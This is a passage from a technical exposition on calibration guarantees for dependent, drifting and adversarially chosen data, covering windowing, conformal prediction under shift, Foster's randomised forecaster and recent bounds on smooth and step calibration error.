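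Worst-case intervals are narrower if multicalibration is first used for the shifts it can handle. In the hospital example, the weights of 0.25 and 4 already require Γ = 16 if the whole bin has one forecast, and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.88. If patients who live with family and those who live alone get separate forecasts, Γ only has to cover changes within each group. With Γ = 1.5, the intervals are 0.14 to 0.27 for those with family and 0.73 to 0.86 for those alone.

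## Dependent and slowly drifting data

The shifts considered so far are between one calibration population and one target population. Data that arrive over time can also be dependent or drift. Dependent labels carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so the forecaster needs more of them. But if frequencies drift, the forecaster should use fewer labels, because old ones no longer reflect current frequencies.

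### Scores that depend on past outcomes

Dependence barely weakens calibration guarantees if past outcomes affect only the scores. Suppose a bank advertises less after a month with many defaults, which changes who applies. If every borrower in a bin still defaults with probability q, whatever happened before, then each label minus q has mean zero given the past, and the running sum of these differences is a martingale. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the average of a fixed number N of labels differs from q by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²), the same bound as for independent labels.

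However, N may depend on the labels. Suppose q is 10% and the bank stops lending to a bin after its first default. The bin then contains exactly one default, so its average label is 1/N, which has an expected value of 26%. Step 1 of the binning proof fails here because it holds N fixed and assumes that N is independent of the labels.

A simple repair is to use a bound that holds for every N up to n, the size of the calibration set. The union bound gives one, with ln(2Bn/α) in place of ln(2B/α). With 10,000 calibration points, 10 bins and α = 0.1, the ε of a bin with 1,000 points rises from 0.051 to 0.085. The bound that Gupta and colleagues use for early stopping increases ε less when samples are large. Step 5 still holds, because the next borrower in the bin also defaults with probability q.

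In the earlier example, daily weather violates the condition because the chance of rain is 0.9 after a rainy day and 0.1 after a dry one. The martingale inequality still shows that the average label is close to the average of these changing probabilities, but that average is a poor forecast for tomorrow.

The forecaster can restore the condition by using one bin for days after rain and another for days after dry weather, so that the probability is constant within each bin. With 1,000 days, about 500 per bin, the corrected bound gives an ε of 0.10 at α = 0.1. The forecasts are also much sharper than a constant 0.5.

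### Correlated labels and blocking

Often the forecaster does not know which part of the past matters, or cannot observe it. Correlation then reduces the effective sample size. In the earlier example of 1,000 loans to 100 households, where each household's ten loans default together, ε rises from 0.051 to 0.163. If loans in the same household have a correlation of only 0.1, the average has the same variance as the average of 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.1) = 526 independent labels. A bank that does not know the correlation can still use ε = 0.163, which comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 100 household averages.

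A time series has no separate households. Theorists instead assume mixing, which means that dependence fades as the gap in time grows. The coefficient β(k) measures how far the past and the future from k steps ahead are from being independent, in total variation. For the weather example it is 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ, which is 0.4 for the next day and about 0.05 after ten days. Blocking turns this into an error bound:

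1. Cut the record into 2m consecutive blocks of a days each, and set the even-numbered blocks aside.
2. The m odd-numbered blocks lie a days apart. Treating them as independent changes the probability of any event by at most (m − 1)·β(a).
3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to the m block averages. If they were independent, their mean would miss the long-run frequency by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²).
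4. Do the same for the even-numbered blocks. The overall average can miss by more than ε only if one of the two halves does, so the failure probability is at most 4·exp(−2mε²) + 2(m − 1)·β(a).

When 10,000 days of weather are split into 250 blocks of 40 days, the error is at most 0.124 with 90% probability. Judging by the correlation between days, the record contains about as much information as 1,111 independent days, which would give a bound of 0.037. Blocking gives a valid but loose bound because it treats each block as a single observation.

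The user must also supply an upper bound on β(k), and the data may not contain enough evidence to justify one. A bank whose data cover only ten years of growth cannot learn from them how long a recession lasts. Even with a valid bound, the result concerns the long-run frequency. That frequency is a reasonable forecast for a day far ahead, but tomorrow's chance of rain still differs from it by 0.4.

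### A binning guarantee for pixels

In *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, Viti and Holler (2026) prove a guarantee for histogram binning itself when labels are dependent. A segmentation model gives each pixel a probability, for example of belonging to a tumour. Neighbouring pixels usually have the same label, so an image with 50,000 pixels contains far fewer than 50,000 independent labels.

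Their proof reveals the labels in a bin one at a time and limits how much each new label can change the expected average. Let Rᵢ be the expected number of labels, counting label i and those after it, that would change if label i were flipped. Let vᵢ be the variance of label i given the labels before it. Both take their largest value over all possible pasts. Solved for the error, the bound for a bin with N labels is

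ε = √(2S·ln(2B/α)) + c·ln(2B/α),

where S = Σ vᵢRᵢ²/N² and c is the largest Rᵢ divided by 3N. For independent labels every Rᵢ is 1, and S is the usual variance of an average, q(1 − q)/N. In the household example, the first loan in each household has Rᵢ = 10 and the other nine have no variance left, so S is q(1 − q)/100. The formula thus finds the 100 effective labels without being told about them. With 10 bins and α = 0.1, ε is 0.18 for a default rate of 50% and 0.063 for a rate of 2%, so the bound improves greatly on 0.163 for rare events.

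Rᵢ is unknown in practice, so Viti and Holler estimate it by training a small network to predict each label from earlier ones and fitting a curve to the way influence fades with distance. The resulting guarantee is approximate. They also treat the number of pixels per bin as fixed. Going from the bin average to a calibrated forecast further requires assuming that, once a pixel's bin is known, the bins of other pixels give no further information about its label. They acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong.

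In tests on nine sets of medical and everyday images, the observed errors of binning were consistent with the estimated bound, whereas the bound that assumes independent pixels was too low. Of the seven recalibration methods tested, only binning kept its largest error over all forecasts below 0.1 with more than 90% probability. As few as 50 calibration images were enough for a useful bound. The images themselves came from one distribution, so these results do not carry over to a series whose frequencies change.

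### How far back to look

When a bin's true frequency drifts, the forecaster can estimate it by averaging only the bin's w most recent labels. A short window leaves a large sampling error, and a long one includes labels from when the frequency was different.

Suppose the labels are independent and the frequency moves by at most Δ = 0.0001 per observation in the bin. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% probability the average label is within √(ln 40/(2w)) = 1.358/√w of the average frequency over the window. The frequency i observations ago differs from the next one by at most iΔ, and averaging this over the window gives about Δw/2 = 0.00005w. The total error is therefore at most

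1.358/√w + 0.00005w.

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (1.358/Δ)^(2/3), or about 569 observations.

| Window w | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.005 | 0.141 |
| 300 | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| 569 | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.093 |
| 3,000 | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0.175 |

Any window between 300 and 1,000 labels comes within 0.01 of the best total. Weights that decay smoothly with age do no better in this analysis. If each label counts 0.9965 times as much as the next newer one, the bound is again 0.085.

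More data cannot reduce the error below this level, because the extra labels are too old. The lowest total error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate Δ, so the drift must be eight times slower to halve the error. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) cites earlier proofs that the same cube-root rate is the best possible for learning classifiers from drifting data.

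Drift per observation is greater in bins that fill slowly. If a default rate changes by one percentage point a month, a bin with 100 loans a month has Δ = 0.0001, but a bin with 10 loans a month has Δ = 0.001. The smaller bin's best window is only 123 observations, and its error is 0.18. Correlation within a bin also increases the error. If the labels in the larger bin come in blocks of ten identical labels, its best window grows to about 1,230 observations and its error is again 0.18.

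Delayed labels add an error that no choice of window can remove. If the bank learns of defaults a year late, the data for the bin with 100 loans a month are 1,200 observations out of date, and the bin's default frequency may have moved by another 0.12.

### When the drift rate is unknown

Forecasters can rarely justify the limit on Δ that the calculation needs. Each moment has at most one label, and a single 0 or 1 is almost no evidence of the frequency at that moment. In the best window, which has 569 observations, a steady drift makes the average frequencies of the two halves differ by only 0.028. If the frequency is near 50%, the observed difference between the halves has a standard error of 0.042, so the drift is practically undetectable.

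Mazzetto and Upfal choose the window without knowing or estimating the drift. Their algorithm starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window until the average over the doubled window differs from the average over the current one by more than a set threshold. It then keeps the current window. They prove that, with high probability, the error is at most a constant factor larger than the bound for the best window. If there is no drift, the algorithm uses nearly all the data with almost no loss of accuracy. The proof assumes independent observations.

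The constant factor is large enough to matter. Suppose a bin's frequency has risen from 0.10 to 0.92 over the last 8,192 observations, at a steady 0.0001 per observation. For a single bin at 95% confidence, the threshold for doubling a window of 4,096 is about 0.26. The averages over the original and doubled windows differ by 0.2, so the algorithm doubles the window and forecasts about 0.51. Its error of 0.41 is nearly five times the bound for the best window. A practitioner would want a smaller threshold, but the proof would not cover it. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) replaces the fixed estimate of the sampling error with one calculated from the data, which can tighten the bounds. Estimating a bin's frequency is the simplest case of learning a drifting discrete distribution, because there are only two possible outcomes.

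Another option is to restart the estimate after a fixed number of data points. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) does this when testing whether an updated model is worse than the old one, using confidence intervals that remain valid however often one looks at them, with an intended failure rate of 5%. Under simulated bursts of drift, intervals that were never restarted missed the moving average 15.6% of the time. Intervals restarted every 2,000 points missed the average of their own window 6.5% of the time, but that average is easier to capture than the current frequency, which may already have changed.

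Real data often do not drift steadily. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) studied 40 million online advertisements shown over ten days in 2014. Liu trained three models to predict clicks and recalibrated them for each test day with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, fitted to data from the hours just before it. With a six-hour window, recalibration made calibration worse in 13 to 17 of 36 cases, depending on the random seed. A 12-hour window reduced this to 3 to 5 cases, but a 24-hour window increased it again.

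Sampling error does not explain this pattern, because even the six-hour windows held at least 620,000 advertisements. When Liu thinned the 12-hour window to 5% of its size, it kept 88% of its benefit, so the span of hours mattered more than the number of labels. The last few hours of a day may be unlike the next day. Before one test day, a model's forecasts were on average 0.7 percentage points too low in the six-hour window, but on the test day they were 0.3 points too high. A correction learned from that window would have raised forecasts that were already too high. Ten days of one company's data cannot establish 12 hours as a general rule, but they show that a forecaster should compare several windows on later data. Online Platt scaling replaces the window with small adjustments after each outcome.

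### Prediction sets for changing data

Conformal prediction has stronger guarantees for changing data than histogram binning, but they concern coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, build an interval around each prediction from the model's past errors and give recent errors more weight. The forecaster must fix the weights in advance, unlike importance weights, which depend on the inputs. They prove that, compared with exchangeable data, the coverage falls by at most

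Σ w̃ᵢ·dᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of past point i as a share of the total, with the new point counting as 1. The distance dᵢ is the total variation between the distribution of the errors as they stand and their distribution after point i and the new point swap places. The theorem makes no assumption about how the data arose, but it is informative only if the weighted distances are small.

If data are independent and their distribution moves by at most Δ per step in total variation, weights that shrink by a factor of 0.99 for each step back in time limit the loss of coverage to 2Δ/(1 − 0.99). With Δ = 0.0001, this limit is 0.02, so intervals designed for 90% coverage keep at least 88%. If the distribution instead changed abruptly k steps ago, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.007 after 500.

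Unlike the bound for a drifting bin, this one has no term for sampling error. A forecaster who discounts old data heavily gets wider intervals instead of lower coverage. If all past weights are zero, the interval is valid but uninformative because it contains every possible outcome.

Barber and her colleagues tested weighted conformal intervals on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%, and weighted intervals covered 89.0%. Refitting the prediction model with more weight on recent data gave 89.3% coverage and narrower intervals than the ordinary method. When they shuffled the data, all three methods covered about 90%, so the loss of coverage came from the order of the data.

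Weights chosen in advance can still be wrong. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead correct the sets after each outcome. Let α be the intended miss rate and αₜ the miss rate for which the method builds its set in round t. After each round, it sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

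The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes and has a short proof. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every outcome and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. Therefore αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change after T rounds is γT times the gap between α and the actual miss rate, so the gap is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). With α₁ = 0.1, this bound is 0.18 after 1,000 rounds and 0.018 after 10,000.

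This is a long-run average, so the method can cover too little for long periods if it covers too much later. With a larger γ, the method reacts faster but its sets fluctuate more, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes performance as highly sensitive to this choice. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds that apply to shorter periods and do not require knowing the size of the shift in advance.

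A forecaster can also meet the long-run target without learning anything. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that it can output the set of all labels in 90% of rounds and the empty set in the rest. When they sorted 20 years of stock-market data so that the hardest cases came last, adaptive conformal inference behaved similarly, outputting the widest possible interval on most days.

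The method of Bastani and his colleagues produces multivalid prediction sets, which must reach the target coverage within each group in a chosen collection, separately for each range of thresholds the method uses. It records past coverage for every combination of group and threshold range, then chooses at random between two neighbouring thresholds so that past errors tend to cancel. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the data, provided that no single value of the error score is too likely, which adding a little noise can ensure. For a combination that occurs in n rounds, the coverage error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The proven bound also grows with the number of groups and threshold ranges, but Bastani and his colleagues believe this growth is an artefact of their proof.

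Even multivalid coverage does not give calibrated probabilities. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers default with probability 2% and half with probability 18%. If the bank outputs the set "no default" for everyone, the set is right 90% of the time but does not show that one half is nine times as risky as the other. Treating the halves as separate groups would bring coverage to 90% in each, but the sets would still not give the bank either default rate. Calibrated forecasts of 2% and 18% give both rates, and the bank can also use them to calculate that the set "no default" covers 98% of one half and 82% of the other.

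## Calibration against adversarially chosen outcomes

Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run coverage on every sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks. A forecaster can obtain a similar guarantee for the calibration of probabilities. This guarantee holds under any drift or dependence, but it applies to the whole record of forecasts, not to any single one. To obtain it for the usual measure of calibration error, the forecaster has to choose forecasts partly at random.

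### The forecasting game

Theorists describe the problem as a game between a forecaster and an adversary that lasts T rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The forecaster chooses a probability distribution over possible forecasts, for example 0.35 with probability 1/3 and 0.45 with probability 2/3.
2. The adversary, who knows this distribution and all past forecasts and outcomes, picks the outcome y, which is 0 or 1.
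3. The forecaster draws the forecast p from the distribution without knowing y.
4. Both players see p and y.

The total ℓ1 error after T rounds is

Σ |Σ (p − yₜ)|,

where the inner sum runs over the rounds with forecast p and the outer sum over all the forecasts used. Dividing by T gives the ℓ1 calibration error. The forecaster succeeds if the total grows more slowly than T whatever the adversary does, because the average error per round then goes to zero. Since forecasts are random, the guarantees below limit the expected error.

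An adaptive adversary reacts to past forecasts. An oblivious adversary fixes the outcomes, or a random process that generates them, without looking at the forecasts. The weather is oblivious in this sense. Neither kind can react to the current forecast, because step 2 comes before step 3. The game therefore does not cover the navigation app whose drivers avoid a road after reading that a jam is likely, or a bank whose forecast sets the interest rate, if the rate affects whether the borrower defaults.

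### Why the forecaster has to randomise

If the forecaster does not randomise, the adversary can make every forecast miss by at least 0.5 by picking outcome 1 when the forecast is at most 0.5 and outcome 0 otherwise. For example, if the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day, it rains every day. All rounds with the same forecast have the same outcome, so the errors cannot cancel, and the ℓ1 calibration error is at least 0.5 however long the game lasts.

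Every deterministic method fails on some fixed sequence of outcomes, because anyone who knows the method can calculate the whole sequence beforehand.

Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), showed that a forecaster can achieve calibration against an adversary if allowed to randomise the forecasts. The adversary may know everything except the current random draw. Gupta (2023), in *Post-hoc calibration without distributional assumptions*, considers this restriction on the adversary extremely mild, since it only requires the outcomes to be independent of the random bits on the forecaster's computer.

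Sergiu Hart later gave a proof that shows why hiding the draw matters so much. Suppose the adversary had to announce the probability q of outcome 1 before each forecast. The forecaster could then say q, rounded to a grid, and would be nearly calibrated. In the real game the forecaster has to commit first. But the minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game between two opponents who may randomise, the order in which they reveal their strategies does not change the achievable result. Some randomised forecasting strategy must therefore do as well against every adversary as the forecaster who hears q. The theorem does not provide a practical way to find this strategy.

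### Foster's algorithm

Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a simple explicit method. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and uses only their midpoints as forecasts. With m = 10, the forecasts are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A forecast is in good order if the average outcome on the rounds that used it lies in its own interval, or if it is still unused. Otherwise it has an excess or a deficit:

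- The excess is the number of 1s at that forecast minus the number that would put the average at the upper edge of the interval.
- The deficit is the number of 1s that would put the average at the lower edge minus the actual number.

In each round, the forecaster applies two rules:

1. If some forecast is in good order, use it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has an excess and the upper a deficit. Choose between them at random, giving the lower one a probability proportional to the upper one's deficit, and the upper one a probability proportional to the lower one's excess.

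Such a pair always exists when rule 1 does not apply. The lowest forecast cannot have a deficit, because no average is below 0, so it must have an excess. Similarly, the highest forecast must have a deficit. Going from lowest to highest, some forecast with an excess must therefore be followed by one with a deficit.

Suppose the forecaster has said 0.35 on 100 days, of which 46 were rainy, and 0.45 on another 100 days, of which 37 were rainy. The intervals around these two forecasts meet at 0.4, so 0.35 has an excess of 46 − 40 = 6 rainy days and 0.45 has a deficit of 40 − 37 = 3. If every available forecast has an excess or a deficit, the forecaster says 0.45 with probability 6/9 and 0.35 with probability 3/9.

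If the adversary now picks rain, the excess rises to 6.6 if the forecast was 0.35, and the deficit falls to 2.4 if it was 0.45. Before the round, the sum of the squares of the excess and the deficit was 36 + 9 = 45. Its expected value afterwards is

1/3 × (6.6² + 3²) + 2/3 × (6² + 2.4²) = 45.36.

If the adversary picks a dry day, the expected sum is 45.16. The probabilities balance the possible gain at one forecast against the possible loss at the other, so the expected sum changes little whichever outcome the adversary picks. If the forecaster always said 0.35 in this position, the sum could rise to 52.6.

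The remainder is at most 1 in each round. Under rule 1, the sum of squares also rises by at most 1, because a forecast with no excess or deficit can gain one of at most 1 in a single round. The expected sum of squares over all forecasts is therefore at most T after T rounds.

Foster's proof uses Blackwell's approachability theorem, a 1956 result about games whose payoff is a list of numbers rather than a single number. The list contains the excess and deficit of every forecast, and the forecaster tries to bring the average of each to zero or below. The calculation with squares uses the same idea without the general theorem. Foster points out that the method randomises only between neighbouring forecasts, so it hides at most the last digit of the forecast.

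### Balancing rounding against noise

The total ℓ1 error of this method has two parts. An average anywhere in a forecast's interval can differ from the midpoint by up to 1/(2m), which adds at most T/(2m) over T rounds. The excesses and deficits make up the rest. There are at most m of them, and the expected sum of their squares is at most T, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their expected sum is at most √(mT). The expected total is therefore at most

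T/(2m) + √(mT).

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but spreads the rounds over more forecasts, each with its own noise. The total bound is smallest at m = T^(1/3), where it equals 1.5·T^(2/3). The table shows the bound per round for a million rounds.

| Number of forecasts m | Rounding | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.053 |
| 30 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
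| 300 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The best bound on the error per round after T rounds is 1.5/T^(1/3), which is still 0.15 after 1,000 rounds. Halving the bound takes eight times as many rounds, whereas histogram binning on i.i.d. data needs only four times the data to halve its error. However, histogram binning can be completely wrong if the distribution of outcomes changes.

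If the forecaster keeps m fixed instead of refining the grid, the error in excess of the rounding term 1/(2m) falls as 1/√T. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that no randomised forecaster on such a grid can achieve a faster rate against every adversary.

As with i.i.d. data, the ℓ1 calibration error can be small even when a rarely used forecast is far off. If a forecast is used in 1% of rounds and differs from the average outcome in those rounds by 0.9, it adds 0.009 to the ℓ1 error.

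### How small the ℓ1 error can be

For more than two decades, the best known upper bound on the total ℓ1 error was of order T^(2/3). Independent coin flips give a lower bound of order √T, because no forecaster can avoid the error caused by their random variation. In 2021, Qiao and Valiant showed that an adaptive adversary can force an error of order T^0.528, so adversarial outcomes are harder than random ones. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan et al., 2024) proves that some forecaster achieves an error of order T^(2/3 − ε) for a small constant ε > 0, and that an adversary can force an error of order T^0.54389. This adversary is oblivious, so outcomes can be this hard even when they do not react to the forecasts.

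Both results rely on a game with plus and minus signs. The possible forecasts form a row of cells from low to high. A plus in a cell means that outcome 1 has been too frequent at that forecast, and a minus means that it has been too rare. The minimax argument allows us to assume that the forecaster knows today's true probability. If it is 0.6 and the cell for 0.4 has a minus, the forecaster can say 0.4. Outcome 1 is then more likely than the forecast implies, which makes up for some of the missing 1s. Saying 0.8 instead would offset some of the excess 1s if that cell has a plus, but would add to the shortage if it has a minus.

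In the sign-preservation game, one player represents the adversary and the other the forecaster. In each round, the adversary chooses an empty cell, which represents the current true probability. The forecaster may erase any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right, and must then put a plus or a minus in the cell. The forecaster controls the sign by rounding the true probability down or up. The adversary wants as many signs as possible to survive, because each one represents an uncorrected error. Qiao and Valiant invented the game, and Dagan and his colleagues added the rule that the adversary may reuse a cell after its sign has been erased.

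The adversary can always save a few signs by repeatedly halving the row. With seven cells, the adversary starts at cell 4. After the forecaster puts a sign there, the adversary plays only to the right of it if it is a plus and only to the left if it is a minus, so the forecaster can never erase that sign. The adversary next chooses the middle of the three cells on that side, then the one cell that the same rule leaves available, and all three signs survive. With 1,023 cells, the same strategy saves ten signs.

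With better strategies, the adversary can save many more signs. If it could save a fixed share of n signs in n rounds, a total calibration error of T^(2/3) would be optimal up to logarithmic factors. Dagan and colleagues prove that the forecaster can prevent this by keeping the number of surviving signs below a multiple of n^(1 − ε), which gives a total calibration error of order T^(2/3 − ε/18).

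Their forecaster recursively splits the row into halves and plays a separate game in each. When the adversary moves from the left half to the right, the forecaster erases all minuses on the left, and when the adversary moves back, the forecaster can erase all pluses on the right. An adversary who keeps switching therefore loses many signs, while one who finishes with the left half before moving right loses only the minuses on the left. The forecaster responds by favouring minuses on the right. This leaves fewer pluses there, and the minuses already erased on the left offset the additional ones on the right.

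This proof relies on the minimax argument, so it does not give a usable algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) provides one. Zhang's forecaster replaces the unknown true probability with an estimate, feeds the estimate to the method of Dagan and his colleagues, and uses a Blackwell-style correction to stop the differences between estimates and outcomes from building up. The error bound is the same apart from a factor of log₂ T.

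The algorithm is efficient only in the theoretical sense that its running time is polynomial in T. The running time grows as T^(7/2) log₂ T, so a million rounds take on the order of 10²² steps. The gain in accuracy is also unlikely to matter at that length. The proofs do not give a value for ε, but even ε = 0.1 in the exponent 2/3 − ε/18 would reduce T^(2/3) by only 7% after a million rounds, less than the logarithmic factor in the error bound adds. Foster's method remains the more sensible choice for producing forecasts in practice.

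### Forecasts that are almost calibrated

The rates are slow partly because the ℓ1 error treats nearby forecasts separately. Suppose that half of all days are rainy, and that a forecaster says 0.51 before every rainy day and 0.49 before every dry one. Like the tilted forecast in the first section, these forecasts have a large ℓ1 error (0.49), although each is only 0.01 away from the constant forecast 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated.

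Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, propose to measure calibration by the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. For a sequence, the distance from calibration is the smallest possible value of

Σ |pₜ − zₜ|,

where z₁, …, z_T are forecasts that are perfectly calibrated for the same outcomes. In the example it is at most 0.01 per round.

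The distance is hard to work with directly, because one has to search over all calibrated sequences. Smooth calibration error is a convenient substitute. It is the largest value of

Σ f(pₜ)·(yₜ − pₜ)

over all functions f that lie between −1 and 1 and change by no more than the forecast does. Such a function cannot give forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 very different weights. The best it can do in the example is to give them weights of −0.01 and 0.01, and the error is then 0.0049 per round. But if forecasts near 0.5 are consistently too low, a function that is large around 0.5 will detect it. Błasiok and colleagues show that smooth calibration error determines the distance up to a quadratic relation, and that no measure based on the same information can do better in general.

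Qiao and Zheng showed in 2024 that a forecaster can keep both measures to order √T against every adversary. A year later, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave a deterministic method whose distance from calibration is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence. After 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.02 per round, compared with 0.07 for the ℓ1 error of Foster's method.

The earlier impossibility result does not apply here, because a forecaster can stay close to the adversary's threshold. Suppose the forecasts alternate between 0.499 and 0.501, and the adversary picks 1 for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0 for higher ones. The outcomes then alternate too, and the ℓ1 error is 0.501, but the forecasts are within 0.001 of a constant forecast of 0.5, which is calibrated.

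Proving that √T is optimal for these measures is surprisingly hard, because fair coin flips do not force an error that large. Always saying 0.5 typically leaves a difference of order √T between the number of 1s and the sum of the forecasts, but after too many 1s the forecaster can say slightly more than 0.5 until the difference disappears. With such small adjustments, the smooth calibration error on coin flips grows only as a power of log T. Qiao and Zheng could therefore prove a lower bound of only T^(1/3).

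Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, close the gap with an adversary who makes these adjustments costly. The adversary keeps track of S, the number of 1s so far minus the sum of the forecasts, and picks outcome 1 with probability

1/2 + S/(4r), where r = √T/3.

For T = 10,000, r is 33.3. When S is 20, outcome 1 has a probability of 0.65, and the forecaster must forecast more than that, for example 0.7, to bring S down. When S is −20, the probability is 0.35, and the forecast must be lower than that to bring S back up. High forecasts are therefore too high and low forecasts too low, and these errors are far enough apart on the scale for a smooth weighting function to detect both. If the forecaster adjusts too little and S reaches r or −r, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end, so S can never move back toward 0.

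Every forecaster therefore has an expected smooth calibration error of at least 9√T/155, or about 0.058√T. Ji and Gu also convert the adversary into an oblivious one with the same bound. Because the distance from calibration is at least half the smooth calibration error, √T is the optimal rate for both. The constants in the lower and upper bounds on the distance are still far apart, at 0.029 and about 2. Ji and Gu acknowledge that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, developed some of the proof ideas under their guidance.

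Forecasts with a small distance from calibration can still lead to bad decisions. The forecaster in the earlier example says 0.499 before every rainy day and 0.501 before every dry one. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 is wrong every day, while someone who always takes one is right half the time.

*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) introduces step calibration error to cover such decisions. For each threshold a, yₜ − pₜ is summed over all rounds with a forecast of at most a, and the error is the largest absolute value of these sums. In the umbrella example, a threshold of 0.499 gives an error of 0.25 per round. If the error is small, anyone who trusts the forecasts will do almost as well, averaged over all rounds, as they would with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency. Qiao and Zhao give a randomised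 method with an expected error of order √(T log T) against adaptive adversaries, so the guarantee for decisions is only slightly weaker than the one for the distance.

The next table compares the rates, omitting constant factors. The squared error weights each group's squared gap by the number of rounds in that group. The lower bound for step calibration follows from the one for smooth calibration, because the smooth error is at most twice the step error.

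| Total error after T rounds | Achievable | Unavoidable | Random forecasts needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 error | T^(2/3 − ε) | T^0.544 | Yes |
| Squared error | T^(1/3) | T^0.086 | Yes |
| Step calibration error | √(T log T) | √T | Yes |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration | √T | √T | No |

All these measures can reward dishonest forecasts. On fair coin flips, a forecaster who adjusts forecasts to cancel past errors gets a much lower smooth calibration error than one who truthfully says 0.5. Qiao and Zhao show that calculating the step error on a random half of the rounds greatly reduces this incentive if the true probabilities contain some noise. They also prove that, without noise, no measure can remove this incentive if it protects decisions and gives a low error to honest forecasts of coin flips.

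### Interval forecasts

A forecaster who may announce a short interval can control the ℓ1 error without randomizing. Gupta and Ramdas let the forecaster name two neighbouring forecasts, such as 0.35 and 0.45. The round then counts as a forecast of whichever value is closer to the outcome, 0.45 if the outcome is 1 and 0.35 if it is 0.

Their method is Foster's, except that it announces both neighbours when Foster's would choose between them at random. In the earlier example, 0.35 has too many 1s and 0.45 has too few. A rainy day now counts towards 0.45 and reduces its deficit, while a dry day counts towards 0.35 and reduces its excess. Whichever outcome the adversary picks, it repairs one of the errors. As a result, no excess or deficit ever exceeds 1, and the ℓ1 error is at most

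1/(2m) + m/T,

even if the adversary sees the interval before picking the outcome. With 10 forecasts and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 0.001, compared with 0.032 for Foster's method. If the forecaster refines the grid to m = √(T/2), the total error is at most about √(2T), which is below the T^0.544 that an adversary can force on single forecasts in a long enough game.

The improvement comes from more lenient scoring. Gupta and Ramdas argue that "0.4, give or take 0.05" is about as useful to a layperson as a single number, and they compare their intervals to the pair of probabilities in Venn-Abers prediction. Both have a drawback for a bank that needs one probability to price a loan, because which of the two numbers counts is known only after the outcome. Gupta and Ramdas suspect that the rate of 1/T for a fixed grid is optimal, but have not proved it.

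### Sequences that are not fully adversarial

Most real sequences are neither i.i.d. nor chosen by an adversary. For i.i.d. outcomes, a very simple method is nearly optimal. It divides time into periods, each as long as all the earlier ones together, and throughout each period it predicts the average of the outcomes before that period. Its total ℓ1 calibration error over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. But if the first half of a sequence is all 0s, the second half is all 1s, and the last period starts at the midpoint, the method predicts 0 throughout the second half, and its total error is about T/2, or 0.5 per round.

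Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, give a method that approaches the i.i.d. rate on easy sequences and keeps the T^(2/3) rate on the hardest. They measure the difficulty of a sequence in two ways. C is the sum, over all rounds, of the distance between the true probability of outcome 1 and the median of these probabilities. W is the number of segments within which the probability stays constant. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total ℓ1 error is at most of the order of the smaller of

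√T + (TC)^(1/3) and √(WT).

The forecaster needs to know neither C nor W. Suppose that the chance of rain jumps from 0.2 to 0.4 halfway through a million rounds. Then C is 100,000, and the first expression is about 5,600. But W is only 2, so the second is about 1,400, close to the 1,000 for i.i.d. data and well below the 10,000 for the hardest sequences. If the probability is instead 0.3 except in 1,000 scattered rounds that an adversary controls, there may be 2,001 segments and the second expression is about 45,000. Since C is at most 700, however, the first is only about 1,900. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show relative difficulty and not actual errors.)

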